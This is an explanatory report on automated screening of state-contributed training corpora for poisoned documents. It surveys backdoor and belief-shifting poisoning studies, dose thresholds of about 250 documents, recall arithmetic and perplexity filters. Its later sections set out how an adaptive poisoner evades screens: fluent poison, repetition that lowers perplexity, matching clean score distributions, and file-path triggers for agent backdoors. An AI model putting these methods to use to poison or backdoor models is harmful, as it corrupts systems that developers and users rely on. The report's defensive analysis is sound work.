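# Automated screening of contributed training data for poisoned text planted by states

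## What is being screened, and against whom

Automated screening of training data uses software to find harmful documents in a body of text before developers train an AI model on it. When several states build one model together, each may supply a body of text, called a *contributed corpus*. Any of them could include a *poisoned document*, which is a text placed in the training data to give the model a behaviour its developers do not want. The other states would not easily notice that behaviour in the finished model. An *ingestion screen* is an automated check that the project runs on contributed text before admitting it to training.

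The main candidates are four types of screen. Perplexity filters flag text that a language model rates as improbable. Duplicate and pattern detectors flag text that recurs. Embedding clustering converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together, and then searches for suspicious groups. Spectral signature methods look for statistical traces that poisoned examples can leave inside a model trained on them. Screening is difficult mainly because contributors who know which checks a project runs can write poisoned text to evade them.

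### How a language model learns from text

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, a token being a unit such as a word, part of a word or a single character. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, describe a model of 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that an international research collaboration called BigScience built and released. They write the probability of a whole text as a product, in which each token's probability depends on the tokens before it:

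p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

During training, software compares the model's prediction for each token with the token that appears in the text, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable.

Developers train language models in two stages. *Pretraining* uses an enormous collection of text, most of it unread by people, to give the model its general abilities. *Fine-tuning* then continues training on a much smaller, chosen set, such as questions with good answers, so that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Some authors call everything after pretraining *post-training*. In both stages the text comes as documents, such as web pages, news articles, court rulings and forum threads. The median document in BLOOM's training corpus is 1,129 bytes long, or somewhat under 200 words of English.

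Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often check fine-tuning sets by hand, while pretraining sets are too large for anyone to verify in full. A sizeable contributed corpus has the same problem, so a joint project would turn to automated screening.

### What poison can aim at

The best-studied aim is to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the *trigger*, is present. A trigger can be an odd string of characters or an ordinary phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) observes that standard evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

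Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks, three of them backdoors. They pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave the models ordinary post-training. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat confidential text from its prompt, and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. Of the three, only the first two survived post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of test prompts that contained the trigger, and without the trigger the poisoned models' output was as fluent as that of clean models.

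The fourth attack shifted a belief or preference for every user, without needing a trigger. For example, a model would recommend one printer maker over another or say that California is larger than Texas. This attack also survived post-training. It would appeal to a state because a slanted answer about a border or treaty reaches everyone who asks. A screen has no trigger string to find, so it must look for documents that repeatedly assert the same thing.

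A contributor could also try to make the model worse at everything by sending large amounts of noise or badly garbled text. None of the four attacks did this (the gibberish backdoor did not degrade output when the trigger was absent). Ordinary quality filters are best suited to stopping this kind of attack, because the text that does the damage is visibly bad.

### From delivery to admission

No published model built jointly by several states offers a pipeline to copy, but BLOOM is close enough to be useful. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) documents its training corpus, 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. The participants in BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, came from 38 countries. They were researchers and members of language communities, not governments, and nobody had reason to treat them as adversaries. They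 selected and documented the sources for 62% of the corpus, including 252 that they entered in a shared catalogue. The remaining 38% comes from a web crawl.

BigScience participants gathered the sources in one place and converted them to a common format, with one field for each document's text and another for its origin. They split the sources by language, then ran cleaning functions, which removed stray matter such as menus and advertisements from documents, and filtering functions, which dropped whole documents. They kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing so that each remained traceable, then merged them for training. In a joint project of states, the natural place for an ingestion screen is after the conversion and before the merger, while each corpus is still separate and every document still carries its contributor's name.

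Laurençon and colleagues distinguish functions that treat each document independently from functions that need the whole dataset. Screens for poisoned text can be divided the same way. A *pointwise screen*, such as a length limit or a perplexity cutoff, judges each document alone. A duplicate detector compares documents with one another, so it can detect a campaign whose individual texts all look innocent.

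BigScience filtered its web crawl to keep text written by humans for humans. The filters removed pages for faults such as too much repetition, too many special characters, too few common function words or too high a perplexity, with cutoffs that native speakers chose for each language. Together they discarded 5.2% of the Basque documents and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. Le Scao and colleagues explain that judgements about content were deliberately left to the people who selected the sources. This is sensible among colleagues, but it gives no protection when the person selecting a source is the suspect.

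Screens also differ in what they need to run. Word counts, duplicate searches, perplexity scores and embeddings need only the text and perhaps an existing model, so a project can compute them on the day of delivery. Several of them compare the text with a *reference corpus*, a body of trusted text used as the standard for what is normal. Spectral signatures, at least in their original form, need a model already trained on the suspect text, because the trace of poisoning lies in that model's internal representations. To use such a method before accepting a contribution, the project must quarantine the text and train a trial model on it. This takes computing time, and a small trial model might not show the same traces as the large one.

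### How to score a screen

Suppose a state delivers 100,000 documents, of which 100 are poisoned. A screen flags 90 of the poisoned ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Its *recall* (or true positive rate), the share of poisoned documents it catches, is 90%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of clean documents it wrongly flags, is 1%.

Many papers report a third figure, the *AUC*, which is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The screen in the example only flags a document or passes it, so the two documents in a pair sometimes tie. It ranks the poisoned document higher in 89.1% of pairs and ties in 10.8%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.945.

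The screen catches 90 of the 100 poisoned documents, but it flags 1,089 documents in total. Only about one in twelve flagged documents is poisoned, so human reviewers would spend most of their time on innocent text. Whether the ten missed documents matter depends on how many the attack needs, which Souly and colleagues put in the low hundreds for one simple backdoor. Researchers measure the harm itself by the *attack success rate*, the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the planted behaviour. Catching a high share of the poisoned documents does not necessarily lower this rate.

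### What a contributing state controls and knows

Published threat models already cover much of this threat. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples in any way and wants the backdoor to stay hidden. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert documents with any content, up to a set share of the data. This attacker cannot choose the order in which those documents appear in training, does not know the model's design, and cannot influence post-training.

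A contributing state has the same powers and some further ones. It chooses every document it sends, including the clean ones, so it can surround the poison with genuine text of the same style and subject. It also chooses the language and, within any quota the partners agree on, the volume. If it is the main source of text in that language, the project may have little independent material for building a reference corpus. However, a state contributes under its own name, so it risks losing its place in the project if a screen catches the poison, a risk that an anonymous editor of web pages does not face.

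A prudent project assumes that contributors know how its screens work. Partners who distrust one another will want to see how the project treats their text, and open projects publish their screening methods anyway. BigScience, for example, released its filtering code for the web crawl, along with the parameters and cutoffs for each language. An *adaptive poisoner* is an attacker who uses this knowledge to write poisoned text that will pass the screens.

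A contributor may not know the exact thresholds (if the project keeps them secret), the final proportions of the corpora in the mix, or what training follows. That ignorance may not protect the project much. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as chats in the formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format their own models later used, and three of the four attacks still survived. Later training helps somewhat. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a poisoned model on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened. How fast it weakened varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to say why.

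### State text already in training data

Direct evidence shows that state-controlled text reaches language models and changes what they say. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*), Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They then searched for long runs of shared wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web crawls. Over 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and a blocklist of official addresses would have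 missed the rest.

To test the effect, the same team further pretrained Llama 2 13b, an openly available model, on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news, matched for topic and date, had a weaker effect. This is the part of the study closest to training on a contributed corpus, but the resemblance is loose because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text and the new documents were concentrated at the end of training. In a joint model, they would be mixed with all the other training data.

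Waight and colleagues also compared commercial models' answers across 37 countries. When asked in a country's own language, the models gave answers more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and it seems to persist in newer systems. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

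The problem extends well beyond China. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from a family of open pretraining corpora. State outlets account for a fraction of a percent of the English pages but up to 17.8% of the Uyghur pages.

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde tried to filter such material out of the training data for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. The company first blocked web addresses linked to Russian propaganda and disinformation, but still found anti-Ukrainian and strongly anti-Western text in what remained. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. Filtering by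 topic also removes sober histories of the war, and it misses slanted asides in articles about subjects such as football.

Propaganda of this kind is written for human readers, who can see what it argues, and it influences a model through volume. Waight and colleagues call the mechanism similar to data poisoning but add that it does not require intent, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. Covert poison is meant for the model. It may make up a tiny part of the corpus, and a reader may not be able to see its purpose. The documents that Zhang and colleagues used to shift models' beliefs without a trigger fall between the two, because each states its claim openly but the campaign behind them is hidden.

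The distinction affects what a screen can do. The partners have to decide whether to admit a government's newspapers, and software can at most help them find the articles, imperfectly. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, built a classifier for political leaning from two language models. On American news articles, it found 59% of those human readers had marked as left-leaning and 75% of those marked as right-leaning, though nobody had written the articles to evade it.

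### Where the evidence comes from

None of these works tested a screen on corpora that states had contributed to a joint frontier model. Souly et al. and Zhang et al. took their clean text from public datasets and made the poison themselves. Tilde's filter ran on text from the open web.

Research on poison detectors has largely studied web crawls, fine-tuning sets, databases from which a model retrieves passages while answering, models that write code, and image classifiers. Some detectors for image classifiers compare training examples that share a label, which isn't possible with pretraining text because it has no labels. An unusual example stands out in a fine-tuning set that holds a few thousand short examples of one kind. It is harder to spot in a national corpus, which mixes statutes, novels, sermons and chat logs and already contains a lot of unusual text.

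## How many poisoned documents a screen may miss

How good a screen must be depends on how much poisoned text an attack needs. Early studies of pretraining expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data, which implies that a larger corpus is harder to poison. More recent experiments suggest that, for simple behaviours, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage, so adding clean text gives little protection.

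### From a percentage to a count

The gibberish backdoor still survived post-training when Zhang and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned training text from their usual 0.1% to 0.001%. But all their models trained on the same amount of text, so a given percentage always meant the same amount of poison (a million tokens at 0.001%). Their experiments therefore could not show whether the attack depended on the percentage or the amount.

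Souly and colleagues separated the two by varying the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the 600-million and 2-billion models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

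The poisoned documents were again meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each began as ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then randomly chosen tokens. The researchers counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents the attack failed, so the threshold for this behaviour lies between 100 and 250 documents.

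Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

For the English-to-German backdoor, the same team continued training a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters, with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into one training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

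In the fine-tuning experiments, the planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Increasing the training set for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula in which that number grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By their formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in 100,000. They caution that many other formulas would fit the same data. Training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

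### How far the figure of 250 carries

The figure of 250 comes from one simple behaviour, measured before any post-training. Applying it to a frontier model is also an extrapolation, since 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens are small by current standards.

Post-training could raise the number of poisoned documents a screen may miss. Souly and colleagues further trained models that had the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers. The backdoor almost disappeared in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and about 100 such examples cut its success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, and a project that does not know what a contributor has planted cannot target its post-training in this way. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the million poisoned tokens whose effect survived ordinary post-training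 were more than twice the roughly 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

A cautious planning figure of 250 poisoned documents seems reasonable. There is some evidence that this kind of backdoor will fail if a project's corpus contains fewer than 100. There is no such assurance with several hundred, although the backdoor might still disappear later.

### A more complicated behaviour needs more poison

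Models easily learn to produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a behavior more useful to an attacker. When the trigger appeared, an AI agent that works by typing commands into a computer was supposed to download a program from the attacker's web address and run it. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training to turn it into an agent.

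They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual punctuation marks that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear naturally in a request from that company's staff. In the 4-billion model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of test prompts and the punctuation trigger on 10.5%, averaged over three training runs. These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The 32-attempt measure is defensible for a deployed agent, which may meet the trigger many times, but its results should not be compared with success rates from studies that give the model one try.

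Larger models were more vulnerable at the same poisoning percentage. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The successful documents were ordinary technical prose that stated the rule linking trigger and command. Documents that demonstrated the behaviour in a chat reached only 3.2% with the same trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model, so a screen that looks for planted chats would target the weaker version of this attack.

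The 0.1% dose amounted to about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, with one training run for each. The table shows a selection of the results. The measure is again at least one success in 32 attempts after all post-training.

| Model size | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | punctuation | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
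| 4 billion | punctuation | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | punctuation | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | punctuation | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | punctuation | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 4 billion | file path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

These runs are too noisy to give a threshold. In the 4-billion model, the backdoor worked slightly more often with 2,500 poisoned documents than with 50,000. In the 1.7-billion model, it worked more often with 50,000 documents than it had on average at the 0.1% dose (4.0%). The 1.4% result shows that a trace of the backdoor can survive at a very low dose, since the same model never issued the command on those tasks without the trigger. But the rate on a single attempt was only 0.07%. The backdoor never worked in any of the five runs with 250 documents.

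Part of the gap between 250 and 2,500 documents comes from their different lengths. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' about 1,680, so 2,500 of the short documents contain roughly as much text as 250 of the long ones. That amount of text reliably trained models to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study, but left a barely measurable backdoor in Hu and colleagues'.

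Hu and colleagues conclude that filters "need to have near-perfect recall", but their results suggest that lower recall may be enough for this behaviour. Cutting the number of poisoned documents from 500,000 to 50,000, as a screen with 90% recall would, reduced the success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model from 20.0% to 0.8%. This is only one pair of runs, and a contributor able to submit ten times as many documents could make up the loss. Still, a screen with imperfect recall may help considerably against behaviours that take many poisoned documents to plant.

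### When the amount of clean text matters

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, offer a partial account of when clean text should dilute poison. They did not study backdoors. They measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, increases:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

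In their training runs, the damage Δ roughly followed a power law in the amount of poison ε, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, with a non-integer exponent a. They prove that if training responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, the damage would generally grow as ε², so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. A non-integer exponent is therefore unexpected.

To explain the odd exponents, they analysed a much simpler learning problem, in which each training example carries information about a single feature and a few rare examples carry far more signal than the rest. A cap, τ, limits the influence of any one example. A high cap keeps the signal from the valuable rare examples but also gives poisoned ones more influence. The best cap balances the signal lost against the harm from poisoning, and it depends on how much clean data there is for each feature.

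If clean data are scarce, a feature has only a few clean examples, and one poisoned example can overwhelm them. The error on that feature is then of order τ², however much clean data the other features have. The poisoned share, ε, determines only how many features are affected, so the total damage from poison is proportional to ε × τ². If clean data are ample, every feature has many clean examples and a small proportion of poisoned ones. The poison shifts each estimate by an amount proportional to ε × τ, so the damage is proportional to ε² × τ².

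With the best cap in each case, the damage grows as follows, where q is larger when extreme examples are rarer:

- scarce clean data: ε^(q/(q+2))
- ample clean data: ε^(2−2/q)

For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 would then cut the damage by a factor of 10 when clean data are scarce and by a factor of 100 when they are ample. Simulations of the simplified problem matched both exponents.

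This suggests why the number of poisoned documents could matter for some attacks and their percentage of the corpus for others. A trigger that appears nowhere else in the corpus resembles a feature with no clean examples, so adding clean text does not contradict it. If the poison is instead a false claim about a famous border, it has to outweigh many clean examples. At least one published attack depends on the percentage. A state that supplies most of the text in its own language may also control how much clean text contradicts its poison.

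This is an analogy, and the theory does not settle how many documents a backdoor needs. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that applying their simplified problem to real language models depends on assumptions nobody has yet established. A few hundred documents is a very small share of a large corpus, and they warn that the power law may not hold at very small shares. They also used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do.

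Clean data can even strengthen poison in some conditions. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers. Every prompt asking for a list mentioned the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written without the German instruction in response to prompts that mentioned another name or no name. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

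They propose that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists the name and the task always occur together, so training on those lists alone gives no basis for linking the German trait to the name in particular. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which lets training distinguish the two. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a related experiment, which used outdated bird names to give a model a nineteenth-century manner, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 reduced the share of responses showing the effect from 77.3% to 7.7%.

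Clarke and colleagues worked with narrow fine-tuning sets, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones. It may not occur in a mixed pretraining corpus. If it does, a project could quarantine a contribution, train a trial model on it alone and find that the model behaves normally, yet the same documents could produce a backdoor once merged with the other states' text.

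### The arithmetic of recall

The following example is hypothetical. A state sends 500 million documents and needs 250 poisoned ones to get through. If the screen has recall r, and catches or misses each poisoned document independently, the number the state must plant is

n = 250 ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose the screen also has a false positive rate of 1%, so that it flags about 5 million clean documents.

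| Recall | Documents the state must plant | Share of its contribution | Poisoned documents among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1 in 2,200 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 200 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.05% | 1 in 21 |

Each improvement in recall multiplies the state's work by ten, but the initial amount is very small. Even against a screen with 99.9% recall, the poison makes up only 0.05% of the contribution. Producing that many documents is feasible, since Hu and colleagues used a commercial language model to write about twice as many. A project should not assume recall this high, because some poisoned comments planted on web pages survive ordinary crawl filtering.

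The formula gives averages, so a state that plants exactly 2,500 documents against a screen with 90% recall has only about an even chance of getting at least 250 through. Planting 2,800 raises the chance to about 97%, so a careful attacker needs only a small margin.

A state that does not expect screening might plant 250 documents. At 90% recall, the screen would catch 225 of them, but it would flag 5 million documents in total, so about one in 22,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at one a minute would take roughly 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person.

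The project could instead delete everything the screen flags without reading it. It would lose 1% of the contribution, much less than BigScience's quality filters removed from its Basque or Bengali web pages. That would leave 25 poisoned documents, probably too few for a backdoor. The low proportion of poison among the flagged documents is a serious problem if the project wants to accuse a contributor, but a smaller one if it only wants cleaner data. However, if nobody reads the deleted documents, nobody learns that there was a campaign, and the state can try again with more documents.

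### Misses are not independent

Documents that serve the same attack tend to resemble one another, so a screen is likely to catch or miss many of them together, which can help either the attacker or the defender.

Average recall can hide an attack that a screen misses entirely. Suppose researchers test a detector on ten attacks, and it catches every document from nine of them and none from the tenth. Its average recall is 90%. At that rate, a state would need to plant 2,500 documents to get 250 through, but a state using the tenth method needs to plant only 250. An adaptive poisoner will look for such a method, so average recall is a poor guide to the attack a project is most likely to face, and the table above can understate the danger.

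Once someone recognises one poisoned document, its similarity to the others helps the defender find them. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment all contained the same trigger, and the command that Hu and colleagues planted always used the same web address. A text search for that trigger or address would find the other documents, including those the screen had missed. The project could then examine everything else the same state had sent.

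Finding one poisoned document takes far less reading than finding them all. In the hypothetical case with 250 planted documents and 90% recall, reviewers who read a random sample of about 67,000 flagged documents would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was poisoned. At one document a minute, that would take around 1,100 hours. If the state plants 2,500 documents to overcome the screen, the sample needed falls to about 6,700 documents, or 110 hours. With 99.9% recall and 250,000 planted documents, it falls to about 60 documents. Planting more documents to make up for good recall therefore makes the campaign easier to discover. This is probably the best argument for having people read a sample of the flagged documents even when the project intends to delete them all.

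The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize poisoned documents when they read them. A page that breaks into random characters might look like a damaged file, which is common in web text. Some of Hu and colleagues' documents read like routine notes on a software change. In one of Clarke and colleagues' examples, a reviewer would see a request from somebody called Michael and a list of numbers.

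A state can also reduce what its documents have in common. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, file paths that had never appeared in the poison triggered the backdoor about as often as those that had (92.0% and 92.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model after the first stage of post-training). The poisoned documents therefore did not need to share a path, though they all had to link the company's name to the planted command. Searching a real corpus for the name alone would return mostly harmless text, so investigators would have to notice the command as well.

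## Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter is a pointwise screen. It scores each document by how poorly a language model predicts the text, and flags those with unusual scores. Random characters and jumbled words score high, but poison written in good prose doesn't, and attackers can now use a language model to write that prose.

### The formula

For a text of N tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

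PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Take the sentence "The ministers signed the treaty", and suppose that each word is one token with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the words before it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| ministers | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| signed | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| the | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| treaty | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The last column adds up to 16.34. Dividing by five gives 3.27, and the exponential of that is the perplexity, about 26. A model picking among 26 equally likely words at every step would have the same perplexity. If a meaningless string with a probability of one in a million replaced "treaty", the perplexity would rise to about 229.

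Some authors leave out the exponential, which changes the numbers but not the ranking of documents. Scores from different studies are not comparable, because they depend on the scoring model and on how it divides text into tokens.

### From a score to a decision

Perplexity filtering comes from work on cleaning web text and was not designed to find poison. In *CCNet* (2020), Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues described a pipeline for extracting text in many languages from web crawls. For each language, they trained a simple model on Wikipedia to predict each token from the previous four (a 5-gram model). They scored web documents with it and split each language's documents into three equal groups by perplexity. A low score meant that a page resembled Wikipedia.

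A perplexity filter's accuracy depends partly on its scoring model. A 5-gram model takes little compute to run on billions of pages, but it cannot detect when a paragraph makes no sense after the previous one. More recent studies use neural language models, which use much more of the preceding text. A bigger model is not always better. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, tried three scoring models in a detector for retrieval databases. On one set of factual questions, the detector missed 3.8% of poisoned texts with GPT-2, 4.9% with a model of 560 million parameters and 6.6% with one of 1.3 billion. They conclude that more parameters help, but the detector missed more texts with the 1.3-billion-parameter model than with the 560-million-parameter one.

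The project also needs a reference corpus, both to train a CCNet-style scoring model and to learn what scores clean text usually gets. Cheng and colleagues drew 1,000 random texts from the database they were screening. Doing the same with a contributed corpus would let the contributor influence the standard its own text is judged by.

The cutoff is usually a percentile of the reference scores. If the project flags everything above the 99th percentile, it will wrongly flag 1% of clean documents, provided the contribution resembles the reference corpus. The rate will be higher if the contribution contains more poetry, dialect or badly scanned archives than the reference corpus does.

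Finally, a filter can be one-sided, flagging only high scores, or two-sided, also flagging text that is unusually easy to predict. Such predictable text includes a lot of legitimate material, such as standard contracts and weather reports.

### Poison that reads badly

Perplexity filters should work well against the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied, because its documents contain long runs of random tokens. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can average a perplexity below 50,000 on them. A document that is half ordinary prose with a perplexity of 40 and half random tokens would score at least √(40 × 50,000), or about 1,400. The attacker cannot easily lower this score, because the document needs the gibberish to teach the model to produce it.

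A rare trigger string also raises the score, but averaging dilutes its effect in a long text. Suppose a trigger has five tokens, each with a probability of one in 100,000, and the rest of the text has a perplexity of 40. The trigger raises the perplexity to about 280 in a 20-token message, but only to about 42 in a 1,000-token document.

A trigger can have little effect on a perplexity filter even in a short text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran 445 film reviews through a series of filters with and without a rare-word trigger. The poisoned versions passed 3.4 percentage points less often, entirely because of the perplexity filter. That filter still let through most of the poisoned reviews that would have passed without the trigger.

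Ranking texts by perplexity and reading the highest-scoring ones first does not help much in finding poisoned text. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) planted 50 examples in the training set of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The examples made the model treat a chosen phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film, as praise. None of them contained the phrase, because an algorithm had replaced words one at a time until it was gone, and the results were often barely English.

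The researchers ranked 6,970 training examples by perplexity using a small version of GPT-2. The 622 highest-ranked examples included 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. A random sample of that size would have included four or five, so the ranking was useful, but it still left 32 undetected. One reason was that many genuine reviews were also hard to predict, such as one that began "appropriately cynical social commentary aside". Ranking examples by their distance in an embedding space from misclassified texts containing the trigger phrase found 42 of the 50 after 1,555 examples. To use that method, however, the defender must already know the phrase.

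These are old results on short sentences, and the poison was clumsy by current standards. Still, they suggested that a filter might force the attacker to choose between evading it and keeping the attack strong. *Humpty Dumpty* (2020) suggested the same. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues planted word sequences in a corpus to change the meanings that a model learned for chosen words. When they altered the sequences to get past a perplexity filter, the attack became weaker. If that were generally true, even an imperfect filter would make poisoning harder.

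### Poison that reads well

The compromise mattered because those attacks worked by arranging individual words. An attacker who can state a false claim or a planted rule in an ordinary sentence, as Hu and colleagues did, can keep the text fluent.

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on fluent poison in a fine-tuning set. Their poisoned examples were useful-looking answers with a small addition, such as a product summary that recommended a particular shop. With 25 of these in the set (0.25%), a smaller model trained on the poisoned model's answers gave biased responses to 76.9% of prompts on the target task. Under Gemma2-27B, an openly available model, the biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8 and the benign answers averaged 14.1, so a filter that removed high-perplexity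 text would tend to remove clean answers first.

It might seem that the project could flag low scores instead. Averages alone cannot settle that, because they do not show how far the two groups overlap. Another experiment suggests that the right direction is hard to know in advance. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, used a language model to write documents that make a question-answering system give vague, non-committal answers. They scored these documents and genuine retrieved passages with Llama-2-7B, flagging high perplexity. The same attack method gave quite different results on three sets of questions:

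| Question set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.760 |
| FiQA (financial advice) | 0.197 |

The first result is close to chance. The third means the poisoned document was the more predictable one in about 80% of pairs. Reversing the filter would raise the AUC to 0.803 on the financial questions but lower it to 0.240 on HotpotQA. A project that does not know what the poison looks like has no basis for choosing between the two versions.

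These documents also had to rank highly in a search for a particular question, which limits how an attacker can write them. Training documents do not have to rank in a search, so a contributor should find it easier to match the perplexity of normal text.

A normal perplexity score is weak evidence that a text is normal, because repeating a high-perplexity text can lower its score. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added short optimised strings to malicious documents so that a database search would return them. These documents had a higher perplexity than clean ones, but repeating the text lowered their perplexity below the clean level. A language model can predict the second copy from the first. If it predicted that copy perfectly, the perplexity of the two copies together would be roughly the square root of the original, so 400 would become 20. Rejecting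 text with unusually low perplexity might catch extreme cases, and duplicate detectors look for repetition directly.

### Why no cutoff separates them

The basic problem is that perplexity scores vary widely among clean documents. Suppose that the clean documents in a corpus have a median perplexity of 40, that about two-thirds of them score between 22 and 73, and that the logarithms of their scores follow a bell curve. A cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of these documents would be at about 160, so a poisoned document with a perplexity of 60 would pass. Lowering the cutoff to 60 to catch it would also remove a quarter of the clean documents.

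An adaptive poisoner can match the whole distribution of clean scores. Recall then equals the false positive rate at any cutoff, even if the project rejects both unusually high and unusually low scores. At a false positive rate of 1%, the screen would catch 1% of the poison, so a state that needs 250 documents to get through would have to plant only 253.

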